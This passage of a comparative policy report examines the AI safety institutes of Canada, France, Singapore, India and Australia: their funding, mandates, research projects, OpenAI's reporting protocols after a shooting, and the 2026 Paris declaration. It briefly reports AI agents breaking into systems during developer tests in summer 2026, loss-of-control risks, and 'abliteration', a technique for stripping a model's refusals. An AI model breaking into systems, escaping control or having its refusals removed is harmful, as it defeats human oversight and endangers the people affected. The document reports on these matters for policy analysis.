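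Solomon became AI minister in May 2025, under the new prime minister, Mark Carney. In his first speech, on 10 June, he said he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI (Karadeglija, 2025). Shankar (2025), in *Canada’s new AI minister says he won’t ‘over-index’ on AI regulation*, quotes him saying that Canada's fight was "not to scare people". His priorities were a larger AI industry, more adoption, public trust and Canadian control over the technology.

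Solomon's stated reason was a fear that other countries would "leapfrog ahead of us", according to BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*. American trade pressure may also have discouraged new digital rules, but the AI bill had stalled four months before he took office. He later said that the government would not revive the bill, though it might reuse parts of it.

Carney launched the national strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. The main economic target in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* is to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034. The first of the strategy's six parts is about protecting Canadians and treats safety as a way to increase adoption, as Japan's government does. The strategy cites findings that half of Canadians saw AI as a threat to humanity and that the country ranked 42nd of 47 for trust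 in AI.

The government also promised C$50 million to expand the institute so it could track new risks, do more technical research and "conduct transparent evaluations of AI models". If this is all new money, as the word "expand" suggests, it doubles the institute's total funding to C$100 million. The strategy gives no period for the spending, so the yearly budget may have grown by a different proportion.

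All three tasks are safety work. The government separately listed a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products, and it did not ask the institute to help companies export or to assess foreign competitors.

### The projects, sorted by subject

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a later briefing for Solomon, contains the most detailed list of the institute's research. It is dated September 2025 but describes projects that started in November, so the department must have updated it.

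| Programme | Projects | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR's Catalyst grants, June 2025 | 10 | Misinformation, models that follow human values, and the safety of AI in real use |
| CIFAR's Solution Networks, November 2025 | 2 | AI-generated content in the justice system; AI that treats speakers of some dialects unfairly |
| National Research Council, to late 2025 | 13 | Among others, deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous agents, and tests for AI models |

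These subjects are close to CIFAR's plans at the launch, which included detecting AI-generated content, evaluating advanced models, using AI safely in high-risk settings and protecting privacy. The institute started its project on dialects nine months after the British government ruled out a focus on bias for Britain's institute. None of the subjects in the briefing is mainly about commercial growth.

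None of them is about chemical or biological weapons either, although the department had mentioned bioweapons in 2024. The department gave only examples of the National Research Council's 13 projects, so it may have left out work on weapons. If there was none, the institute lacked this research from the start and did not drop it under Solomon.

The wording of the two briefings changed more than the research did. In 2024 the department wrote about the "safety and ethical deployment" of powerful AI, and later about its "safety and secure deployment". The minister's suggested answer began with the need for safety in 2024 and with the promise of AI in the later version. The institute was funding research on unfair treatment of dialect speakers at the time, so the change from "ethical" to "secure" is poor evidence that its programme was following Britain's toward security.

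The institute's published mission also changed little. In spring 2026 its web page still described the network's November 2024 meeting in the present tense, so the text was probably about as old as the institute. By July, a month after the new strategy, the institute had updated the page but kept the mission almost word for word. The mission covers fraud and impersonation as well as systems that may "be dangerous or hinder human oversight", which is close to loss of control.

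The list of projects ends in late 2025, so it does not show how the institute divided its money in 2026. Neither briefing gives the number of staff, so it is impossible to tell whether the central office grew.

### The Alignment Project

On 30 July 2025, seven weeks after Solomon's speech, the institute joined the British institute's Alignment Project. Canada contributed C$1 million of the project's C$29 million through CIFAR, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. The other funders included Amazon Web Services and the Safe AI Fund, an American investment firm. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher who has warned for years that AI could threaten humanity, joined the advisory board.

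The fund offers researchers grants, computing power for training and running models, and venture capital for those who want to turn their research into a company. BetaKit reports grant funding of C$1.8 million, which is probably the maximum for one project, since the whole fund is 16 times as large.

Canada's share was small, about 3 per cent of the fund. Even so, a government that wanted its safety institute only to support AI adoption would have had no obvious reason to contribute. Alignment research studies systems that act against their developers' intentions without any attacker, and it has little immediate commercial value. Solomon publicly supported the project, saying it would help make the next generation of AI reliable as well as powerful.

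### Tumbler Ridge and OpenAI's protocols

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025, after its systems flagged her account for misuse connected with violence. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures*, the company had not told the police because the case did not meet its criteria for reporting. She had also opened a second account.

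Solomon met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 4 March and said afterwards that he would bring in the institute. According to paNOW's *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026), the institute was to examine OpenAI's model, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reported that it would examine a document from OpenAI on its new systems for finding dangerous users.

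The second version fits the case better. Solomon later said that OpenAI's technology had flagged the account and that human reviewers had decided not to report it. Testing the model might show whether ChatGPT helps someone plan an attack, but not when OpenAI's employees would call the police. To learn that, the institute would need to see the company's internal rules and how staff apply them.

On 10 April Solomon said the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report. "We will get accountability," he promised, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). Less than three weeks later he said the process was unfinished. The institute was still working out "exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI", including sensitive information about algorithms, according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on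 Tumbler Ridge*.

The institute has no power to demand documents, so it had to negotiate. It had some leverage because ministers had threatened OpenAI with legislation, but they might not make such a threat next time.

This was a new kind of task for the institute, which had until then mostly paid for research. Now a minister wanted its judgement on one company's conduct. The task was still within its mission, since the aim was to prevent a widely used AI system from harming people. But CIFAR's programme normally publishes its research openly, whereas Solomon had asked for technical advice to his own office, which he could keep private.

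### Safety returns to the speeches

The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026, and the warnings from AI researchers and executives that followed, changed what Canadian ministers said about regulation. In September Solomon called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing", according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). Asked whether AI threatened human survival, he did not answer directly but cited the institute's C$50 million as proof that the government had already acted.

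*Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that Carney signed a statement by 20 countries on the serious risks of frontier models. He also proposed a "technology stability board", modelled on the international board that monitors the financial system. Solomon said the board would evaluate models before their release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Nearly two years earlier, the government had left open whether its own institute should do that.

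The institute next took on cybersecurity work. On 3 December Solomon gave it C$2 million to study AI-enabled attacks, make AI agents more secure and detect threats earlier, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). A few days earlier, the government had disclosed an AI-enabled attack on its own systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations.

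This grant is weak evidence of a move toward security, because the government had already named cybersecurity as a research subject when the institute opened, and the sum is only 4 per cent of what the strategy promised the institute in June. The institute would need several more such grants, or cuts elsewhere, to become a cybersecurity body.

### A small part of the spending

The government put far more money into other AI projects in 2026 than into the institute, including one on safety.

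| Recipient or purpose | Amount | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| The institute, to expand its work | C$50 million | June 2026 |
| The institute, for cyber defence research | C$2 million | December 2026 |
| LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, which is trying to build a safer kind of AI | C$150 million | September 2026 |
| Regional programme to help businesses adopt and sell AI | C$500 million over five years | October 2026 |
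| A stake in Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI models | C$1.6 billion | Autumn 2026 |

The figure for the regional programme is from BetaKit's *Feds make good on AI Strategy pledge with $500-million top-up*, and the one for Cohere is from BetaKit's *Q&A* with Solomon. The amounts are not fully comparable, because the government may get back what it pays for a stake in a company, and because building AI models costs much more than studying them. LawZero's money is a better comparison because it went to safety research. In September, Solomon cited Bengio's work as evidence that Canada was taking a "very leading" role. That work received three times as much as the strategy had promised the institute.

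The language around Canada's institute changed, but its research programme mostly stayed the same. The evidence for this is strongest for 2025, when Solomon was most dismissive of warnings and the institute kept funding work on misinformation, bias and alignment. The institute kept social harms in its programme, unlike Britain's, and the Canadian government has not given it the commercial tasks of its American counterpart.

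The institute was small when it opened, with 2 per cent of the AI package, and the government has since promised to double its funding. Its tasks have also grown. Research grants can take years to produce results, but a minister who wants to know whether OpenAI's rules are adequate, or how to stop the next cyberattack, needs an answer within weeks. Providing one requires permanent staff and access to companies. So far the government has announced funding for the institute but no right to demand information.

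The government's investment in Cohere adds a conflict of interest. Cohere signed an agreement in 2025 to work with the institute on safety research, and the government now owns part of the company on terms it has kept confidential. If the institute found a serious flaw in a Cohere model, publishing the result could reduce the value of the government's shares.

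## France's INESIA and the Paris declaration of 2026

National security has been one of the tasks of France's institute, INESIA, since it opened in January 2025. At that time, President Emmanuel Macron was trying to attract AI investment to France. By the autumn of 2026 he was calling for international action on the dangers of AI, but this change of emphasis had little visible effect on INESIA's tasks.

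### Four members and two supervisors

The French government announced INESIA on 31 January 2025, ten days before an international AI summit opened in Paris. *Le Gouvernement annonce la création de l’Institut national pour l’évaluation*, Decideo's reprint of the announcement, describes INESIA as a federation of four existing bodies, steered by the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) on behalf of the prime minister and by the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE).

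Part of the cooperation within INESIA predated the institute. Each of its two supervisors already had close ties to one of the four members. The cybersecurity agency ANSSI belongs to the SGDSN, and the DGE manages the administration and finances of PEReN, the centre of expertise on digital regulation, according to LeMagIT's *INESIA* (2025). The other two members, Inria and LNE, agreed on a joint programme to evaluate AI a few days after France backed the Seoul statement of May 2024.

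The government gave INESIA three tasks, and LeMagIT guessed which members would lead each one:

- analysing systemic risks in the field of national security, probably under ANSSI;
- supporting the implementation of AI regulation, probably under PEReN;
- evaluating the performance and reliability of AI models, probably under LNE and Inria.

LeMagIT expected INESIA mainly to give advice, since it has no legal status. One of INESIA's members, LNE, had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over 15 years. These included image processing and robotics systems, so the number is weak evidence that LNE could test a frontier model.

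A later emphasis on security is consistent with INESIA's original mission, because a security office has led it from the start and its first task concerns national security. Publishing five reports on cyberattacks in 2027, for example, would fall within that mission. INESIA would have drifted from its mission if it stopped its other two tasks, such as if LNE's engineers no longer tested whether models were reliable.

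The government also hoped that INESIA would help AI spread. Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI, said it would "enable all the people to use AI in confidence" (Indiplomacy, 2025). The following week, the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a government plan to make France an AI power, presented the institute as a way to create trust and called it a first in Europe. The British institute had opened more than a year earlier, so INESIA could be the first only within the EU.

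In a December review of French AI strategy, ActuIA (2024) credited France with an AI safety institute because the country had joined the international network, but INESIA did not open until January 2025.

### One French word for safety and security

French journalists often use the word *sûreté* for AI safety, but official titles, including INESIA's, tend to use the broader *sécurité*.

The Élysée published the declaration from Macron's meeting of 9 November 2026 in French as *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) and in English as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The French title uses one word, "sécurité", where the English title uses two, "safety and security". The opening sentence uses two words in both languages, "sûre, sécurisée" in French and "safe, secure" in English. The French text therefore clearly distinguishes the two ideas, although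 its title uses the broader word.

Macron used *sécurité* to mean both security and safety in a short post about the meeting. He warned of risks to "notre sécurité collective" (our collective security) and ended by promising progress with a "sécurité" guaranteed by everyone's commitment. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) reasonably translated the second use as "safety". Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, described the same event in Japanese as a meeting on "AI security".

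### The roadmap for 2026 and 2027

INESIA worked for about a year without a published plan. In February 2026 it adopted a roadmap with 11 projects, which LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA* (2026) describes.

| Part of the roadmap | Main work |
|---|---|
| Support for regulation (four projects) | Evaluation tools for the national authorities that enforce the AI Act; quarterly meetings on the Act; a library for testing detectors of AI-generated content; methods for testing the security of AI products |
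| Systemic risks (three projects) | Research on severe risks and ways to reduce them; evaluation of AI agents; France's part in the international network |
| Performance and reliability | Open competitions on particular evaluation tasks |
| Shared work | Software and hardware for evaluations, monitoring of research, and annual scientific meetings |

Support for regulation has the most projects. France has named at least 16 authorities to enforce the AI Act, and few of them are likely to have specialists who can test an AI system. An authority checking whether recruitment software works as its maker claims, for example, could use INESIA's tools instead of building its own.

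SEPIA, the project on the security of AI products, began before the roadmap. ANSSI has led it since 2025, with help from the defence ministry's AI agency. The team lists known attacks on AI systems and ways to limit the damage, and plans to develop tests in which outside auditors try to break into a product.

The projects on systemic risks are closer to what the British institute does. LeMagIT points out that for the gravest risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, outsiders usually have to accept the developers' own assessments. INESIA wants to provide a counterweight. It plans to start by identifying the most relevant research, reviewing ways to reduce the risks, and preparing test datasets, and to do the same for AI agents. These are sensible first steps, but in early 2026 INESIA was still preparing to test for severe risks, while the British institute had been testing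 for them for about two years.

LeMagIT also criticised the roadmap for giving no public dates for the most important results. Without those dates, it is hard to tell whether INESIA is behind schedule.

There seems to be no public figure for INESIA's own budget or staff either. The government planned to rely on the four members' researchers and engineers, who also have other work. ANSSI's workload may soon grow considerably. Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* reports that a cybersecurity bill, which the National Assembly had still not debated in full session in October 2026, would put obligations on about 15,000 organisations in 18 sectors, up from six. ANSSI would have to check thousands of companies, and unless it hired more people, its AI specialists could have less time for INESIA.

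The published work is also hard to count, because the members often publish under their own names rather than INESIA's. At the Paris summit in February 2025, ANSSI presented a guide to managing the cyber risks of AI, which Inria, LNE, PEReN and 19 international partners had signed. All four INESIA members supported the guide, but it was not an INESIA report. France also ran tests in the international network's joint exercise on AI agents.

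### From the summit of 2025 to the meeting of 2026

The Paris summit of February 2025 was the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park, but its host emphasized investment much more than earlier hosts had. The day before it opened, Macron announced €109 billion of private and foreign investment in AI in France over the following years. He compared this with Stargate, the $500 billion American plan for AI infrastructure.

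Macron also promised to cut red tape for data centres. He called this the "Notre-Dame" strategy, after the special powers that had sped up the rebuilding of the Paris cathedral, according to Swissinfo's *Macron pede "reação" europeia na cúpula sobre IA de Paris*. France and its allies feared that Europe would miss out on AI investment. The summit also discussed ethics and common rules, and the US vice-president warned there against too much regulation.

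The government kept the same emphasis when it reported the results a year later. It cited €2.6 billion raised by start-ups and 26 sites secured for data centres, according to *Fiona Slous*, a page of article summaries from Alliancy.

By autumn 2026 the French government was talking much more about the dangers of AI. In September, when France chaired the UN Security Council, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke there, and the French foreign minister warned that the newest models had abilities nobody had anticipated. In October Macron devoted a whole meeting of his defence council to AI. His office called AI a strategic field that, like space and nuclear technology, raised major issues of national security and sovereignty. The SGDSN, one of INESIA's two supervisors, prepares these meetings, so it was closely involved in the new policy.

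On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 people in Paris and online. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), they included leaders from eight other countries, the US Treasury secretary, AI executives and researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. The meeting followed talks between governments and AI companies at the G7 summit in Evian in June.

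The government still wanted growth. The signatories of the November declaration describe the adoption of reliable AI as an unprecedented source of economic, scientific and social progress, and they want to lay the foundations for "safe adoption". But Macron, who in 2025 had mostly promised to build AI faster, asked AI developers in 2026 to accept outside checks.

INESIA did not need a new mandate for any of this. Its founding tasks already covered national security and evaluation when the president was talking mainly about data centres.

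### What the signatories promised

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full English text. It has three main parts.

Governments, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would focus on misuse, especially for cyberattacks and weapons, and on dangers that come from the models themselves, including loss of control. The signatories also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Other governments could then compare, for example, French and Canadian tests of the same model for dangerous cyber abilities.

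**Incident alerts.** The signatories promised to share information and develop early warning systems. They only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents the same way and quickly telling each other about serious cyberattacks and failures of control, and they set no deadline for reports. They would also explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. Governments made a clearer promise to give whistleblowers a confidential way to report systemic risks.

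**Developer responsibility.** Developers committed to disclosing their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They also promised to build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Covering these stages matters because the break-ins of summer 2026 happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies to unreleased models.

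Their promise on independent evaluation is weaker. Developers will support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company could sign the declaration and still refuse an institute's request. On open-weight models, they acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but promised no specific measure against it.

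Governments recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage. ABC Color reported this as a commitment to clarify responsibilities, which is slightly stronger than the English text.

### Who signed

Six governments signed, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reports a list from the Canadian prime minister's office that also has six governments.

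| Group | Signatories on 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Civil society and research groups | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI |

The Dutch government's page also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom as signatories, and leaves out Sakana AI. This is probably a mistake. The nine countries it lists are France and the eight whose leaders took part in the meeting, so someone may have copied the list of participants. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) lists participants and signatories separately, and the Japanese government said it had not signed.

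The United States took part but did not sign, and China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Al Bayan noted that the list of participants included no official representative of the EU, although the EU has the only safety body in this comparison that can compel developers to cooperate. Of the ten founding members of the international network of institutes, only France and Canada signed, which is a narrow base for a declaration that relies on such networks to make test results comparable. Others can still sign.

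Although Japan refused, it did not reject the aims. Takaichi told the meeting that loss of control and the use of AI in cyberattacks were new security challenges requiring international cooperation, according to Jiji Press (*Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*). She offered to work with other countries on risk assessment, using the Japan AI Safety Institute's expertise.

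The next day the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said Japan should not prejudge any specific approach at this stage, El Balad reported. He added that the government was still considering its response in light of international discussions, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). This reason is vague, but it is more plausible because a Cabinet Office working group discussed Japan's own safety duties for advanced AI the day after Kihara spoke. The government may have wanted to settle those duties before accepting an international text.

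Britain's absence is harder to explain, because Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted an international agreement. He offered the British institute's help and planned to make AI a priority when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

### Does the declaration lack teeth?

Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised the declaration for having no means of enforcement. She also noted that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. For example, they did not agree that a developer must stop training a model once it can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. According to Libnanews, the French president's office gave no timetable or penalties.

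The criticism is largely right. Developers promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but that promise adds little where the authorities have set none. In France, the Netherlands and Finland, the AI Act already binds developers of general-purpose models. Canada has no comparable law, so a developer there could keep it without changing anything.

Voluntary promises can still be useful if outsiders can check them. Anyone will be able to see whether the public repository exists and whether it contains results unfavorable to a developer. Outsiders will find it much harder to check that a company's shutdown mechanism works during an internal test.

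INESIA's main problem is access to information. In November 2026 Inria's head, Bruno Sportisse, told reporters that evaluation would remain a utopia if developers refused to share information such as model weights. In Alliancy's *Bruno Sportisse : "L’Inria doit faire de la recherche*, he argues that France needs its own tests, good enough that developers would want to discuss the results with its researchers. Such tests could persuade a company to cooperate if it wants to find flaws before its customers do, but it would have less reason to if it had something to hide.

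France can also work through the EU. On 17 July 2026 the French and German governments agreed that INESIA and the German AI Safety and Security Institute would cooperate more closely on evaluating the most advanced models. They also wanted to strengthen the expertise of the EU AI Office, which can demand access to models, while INESIA has to request it. Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) noted that the two governments named no projects and no funding. If they lend the Office evaluators, French specialists could help to test models that developers would not have given INESIA alone access to.

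## Singapore, Australia and India: bodies that kept or adopted the word "safety"

Singapore's AI Safety Institute has kept its name since May 2024, and the government still gives the same reason for its work, which is that people and companies will use AI more if they can trust it. India announced an AI safety institute in 2025, two weeks before the British government dropped "safety" from its institute's name. Australia announced one that November, after both Britain and the United States had dropped the word.

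### Assurance in Singapore

Singapore's approach to AI safety relies on assurance, meaning tests and documentation that let a buyer trust a product. Like Japan's government, Singapore's expects products to sell better if they pass good tests.

In June 2022, two years before Singapore had a safety institute, communications minister Josephine Teo announced the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. Two public bodies would invest S$50 million in research on "trust technologies" and in growing local talent and businesses, according to EDB's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*. One of them, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), both promotes and regulates the technology industry. IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* explains that the term covers tools for privacy, accountability, fairness and compliance as well as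 safety.

IMDA launched AI Verify, a testing framework for AI, in the same year. A company runs the framework's software on its own AI system to measure, for example, whether a loan model rejects one group of applicants more often than another, or changes its answer after a tiny change in the data. The company also completes a checklist about its procedures, such as who can overrule the system, and records evidence for each answer. AI Verify has no pass mark, and the company can show the resulting report to customers or keep a bad result private.

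The original tests suited models that sort or predict. In 2024 IMDA released Project Moonshot, free software for testing large language models. It combines benchmarks (fixed sets of questions and a way to score the answers) with tools for red-teaming. A bank could use the benchmarks to see how often its chatbot gives harmful answers, and the red-teaming tools to look for ways to make it reveal a customer's details.

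Tools like these help only if the tests match what the product does. In the Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, which maintains the software, paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. General benchmarks were a poor guide to a particular product, and suitable test data rarely existed, so the testers often had to create their own. They learned to check the steps inside a system as well as its final answers. Using one AI model to grade another's answers worked only when skilled people checked the grades.

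The 17 organisations had volunteered for outside testing, so the pilot is weak evidence of how safe an ordinary AI product is. It also tested finished applications. Testing a hospital's summarising tool can show whether the tool leaves out a patient's allergy, but not whether the underlying model could help someone make a chemical weapon.

In January 2026 IMDA published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which is voluntary guidance on AI agents. It advises companies to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can access, and to decide which people are accountable for it and when they must approve its actions. It also advises them to test and monitor the agent and teach users about its limits. For instance, a firm that lets an agent pay suppliers might cap each payment at S$500 and have an employee approve anything larger.

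This advice is sensible for companies that use agents, but it would have helped less with the break-ins of summer 2026, which happened while developers were testing their own models.

### The institute and the Singapore Consensus

The institute handles the more scientific side of this work. The Digital Trust Centre, its home at the university, lists its initial areas of interest as testing and evaluation, safe model design and deployment, content assurance (which includes identifying AI-generated material), and governance. The Singapore AISI also lists developing policies and building partnerships abroad among its tasks, and has led joint tests in the international network.

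The institute's budget is hard to establish. The S$50 million grant pays for the whole centre and started in October 2022, more than a year and a half before the centre became a safety institute. The grant is evidence that Singapore was willing to fund research on trust, but it doesn't measure how much the country spends on the risks of advanced AI.

In April 2025 Singapore hosted a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from leading American AI companies and Chinese universities. They produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came out in May and sorts the research into three areas:

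- assessing the risks of AI systems, including dangerous capabilities and loss of control;
- developing systems that are trustworthy from the start;
- controlling systems after release, by monitoring them and stepping in when they go wrong.

These priorities go well beyond checking products for business customers. But the text did not commit anyone to fund or do the research, so it is better evidence of what Singapore was willing to host than of what its institute does.

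### Why Singapore's language stayed the same

The most convincing explanation for Singapore keeping the word "safety" is that its government presented trust and safety as good for business from the start. The Singapore AI Safety Institute says its host centre aims to help industry digitalise and to strengthen the country's status as a "trusted hub in the digital economy". In May 2025, three months after the British renaming, Teo announced measures that combined AI safety with faster adoption, according to TechNode Global. A year later the digital ministry was still calling trust and accountability key to adoption, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore pushes trusted AI governance with KPMG AI centre*.

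In Britain, Kyle used the new name to help present AI policy as good for the economy. Singapore's government had been making that argument since 2022 without changing any names, so a minister who wanted to emphasise growth in 2025 did not need a new name.

Singapore's rules on AI are also mostly voluntary, which gives companies little to campaign against. This can't be the whole explanation, because the British and American governments renamed their institutes even though those had no power over companies either. Singapore does use compulsory rules in other areas. In March 2026 the ruling party's magazine reported that the government would require home routers to be more secure and work with social media companies to protect children (Petir's *Trust and safety for Singaporeans in the age of generative AI* (2026)). The same package included a programme to help 10,000 businesses become fluent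 in AI.

Political continuity probably helped Singapore keep the word "safety". The People's Action Party has governed since 1959, and Teo was the minister responsible in both 2022 and 2025. In Britain and the United States, new governments renamed institutes that a rival party had set up. But continuity is not necessary, since Korea's institute kept its name under a new president from another party.

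Singapore may also gain from being a neutral host. It depends on trade with both China and the United States, and researchers from both countries could attend a conference on AI safety without appearing to take sides. "Security" would have been a more awkward title at a time when the American government was preparing to look for security flaws in its adversaries' AI. This is a plausible inference from Singapore's position, but its ministers do not seem to have given it as a reason for keeping the name.

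A sceptic could reply that the language stayed the same because the institute has so little power. It can't delay a product or demand access to a model, and its host was already a research centre for trust technology. Carnegie Endowment (2024) described Singapore's model as an institute "tucked into" a research university with a focus on trust. Nobody in business or politics had much reason to attack such a body, so the government faced little pressure to drop the word "safety".

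The sceptic is partly right, and the two explanations are compatible, because work that helps companies and cannot hurt them meets little opposition. There seems to be no public case of the institute having to decide whether to publish a finding that would slow adoption, so its stable language is weak evidence of how it would decide.

### India: a hub with partners

India's government was still deciding what kind of institute it wanted in late 2024. In a parliamentary answer that December, it described a consultation with companies, researchers, civil society and international bodies on the institute's scope and operating model (Rajya Sabha (2024)). According to Carnegie's account from that September, the choice was sensitive because many Indians thought of safety institutes as rule-making bodies, and people in industry feared another office to deal with.

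The Indian government set up its AI safety institute as a research network. The electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced it at the end of January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, the national programme to develop and spread AI. He also announced there that more than 18,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, would be available, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). IndiaAI says the institute's mandate is to advance "science-based and indigenous research" on AI governance and find approaches to safety that suit the developing world.

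The institute works as a hub, with universities, companies and public bodies as its spokes. In 2025 the government invited them to apply as partners by 9 June. Each partner would set up its own "cell" to do the work the institute assigned, according to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists calls for funding. One university might build a tool for auditing algorithms while another tests models in Indian languages. This arrangement is cheap and draws on existing expertise, but the institute may struggle to respond quickly if its specialists all work for someone else, a problem Japan's institute had for two years.

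India's safety budget was small from the beginning. When the government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, it set aside about ₹10,372 crore (a crore is ten million) for the whole programme. About ₹20 crore of that, roughly $2.5 million or 0.2 per cent, was for safe and trusted AI, and it had to cover other research projects as well as the institute. There seems to be no public count of the institute's staff, and such a count would miss most of the people in the partners' cells.

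The work is also hard to assess. More than a year after the announcement, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described the institute as working to build safety, security and trust, with tools and frameworks still in development. That is normal for a new research network, but it provides little evidence of whether India can test a frontier model.

India's choice of name is weak evidence about whether governments were retreating from "safety", because it came before the British name change. The Indian government kept the name for at least a year afterwards, including in material for the general public, but it was under little pressure to change the name because the mandate already combined safety, security and the promotion of Indian research.

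### Australia: "safety" after the renamings

Australia chose the word "safety" knowing what Britain and the United States had done. Industry minister Tim Ayres (2025) announced the institute on 25 November 2025 and said it would carry out technical assessments, publish research and work with partners abroad. *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), a briefing for ministers that the government later released, presented the announcement as a way to reaffirm the commitments Australia had made at the international AI summits. Australia had been a member of the international network for a year without having an institute, so "AI Safety Institute" was the obvious name to use with its partners.

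Australia adopted the word "safety" for its new institute while retreating from safety regulation. The government had dropped its plans for an AI act, mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses and an independent regulator, according to *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI*, a newsletter article by webcam that described the institute as having "no real powers".

The Australian AI Safety Institute is a branch of the industry department. It says its goals are to analyse and test new AI, to help regulators and agencies respond to risks and harms, and to shape the development and governance of AI "in Australia's interests". The department planned four teams: one to track new risks and harms, one to test advanced systems, one to advise agencies on managing risks, and one to work with regulators and follow what they do. The National AI Centre turns the institute's findings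 into advice for businesses, which leaves the institute's staff more time for testing.

The Australian institute covers a broader range of subjects than the British institute has since 2025. Its head is Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist. She planned to cover frontier risks as well as immediate harms, particularly to marginalised and vulnerable people, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. Security has also been part of the institute's work from the start, alongside social harms. It works with the intelligence agencies and studies how malicious instructions spread between AI agents.

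The government gave the institute A$29.8 million over four years and A$7.9 million a year after that. The first four years average about A$7.5 million a year, roughly half of what the American centre receives. At a Senate hearing, independent senator David Pocock asked why the institute's funding was so modest compared with that of its British and Canadian counterparts, Shepparton News reported. Ayres replied that the institute would have features comparable to those of its peers and could deal with the risks, according to AAP's *AI on a budget*.

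Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, made a stronger criticism in April 2026. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations, she wrote that the British institute received 16 times as much money as Australia's and had therefore been able to test Anthropic's Mythos early, while Australia had not. Her ratio looks about right, but money was probably not the main reason Australia lacked early access. Its institute was still being set up that April, and early access depends on agreements with developers. The institute has since signed memorandums with frontier AI companies.

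The institute's staff numbers do not seem to be public. In his July 2026 speech *AI Safety Forum*, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said the team included people who had worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind. In October a senior official told a parliamentary inquiry that the institute had also hired Australians back from Silicon Valley, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'*. A small institute with several experienced evaluators can do useful work, but it can test fewer models than a large one.

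Charlton also reported on the institute's first months. It was already testing frontier models with technical partners, though he named neither the models nor any results. In May Australia had signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes to share testing methods and expertise. Two research projects were under way:

- With the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, the institute was studying the risks of many AI agents dealing with one another. Charlton compared them to city traffic, where jams form even if every driver follows the rules.
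- With CSIRO, the national science agency, and British partners, it was supporting research on how people can oversee and check very capable AI systems. CSIRO led the project and expected results later in the year.

Both projects are more about safety than security. Charlton also made Singapore's argument, calling safety "the enabler" of the AI opportunity. But he spent much of the speech on deception and loss of control, which have little to do with helping companies sell their products.

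### The Medicare breach and the planned regulator

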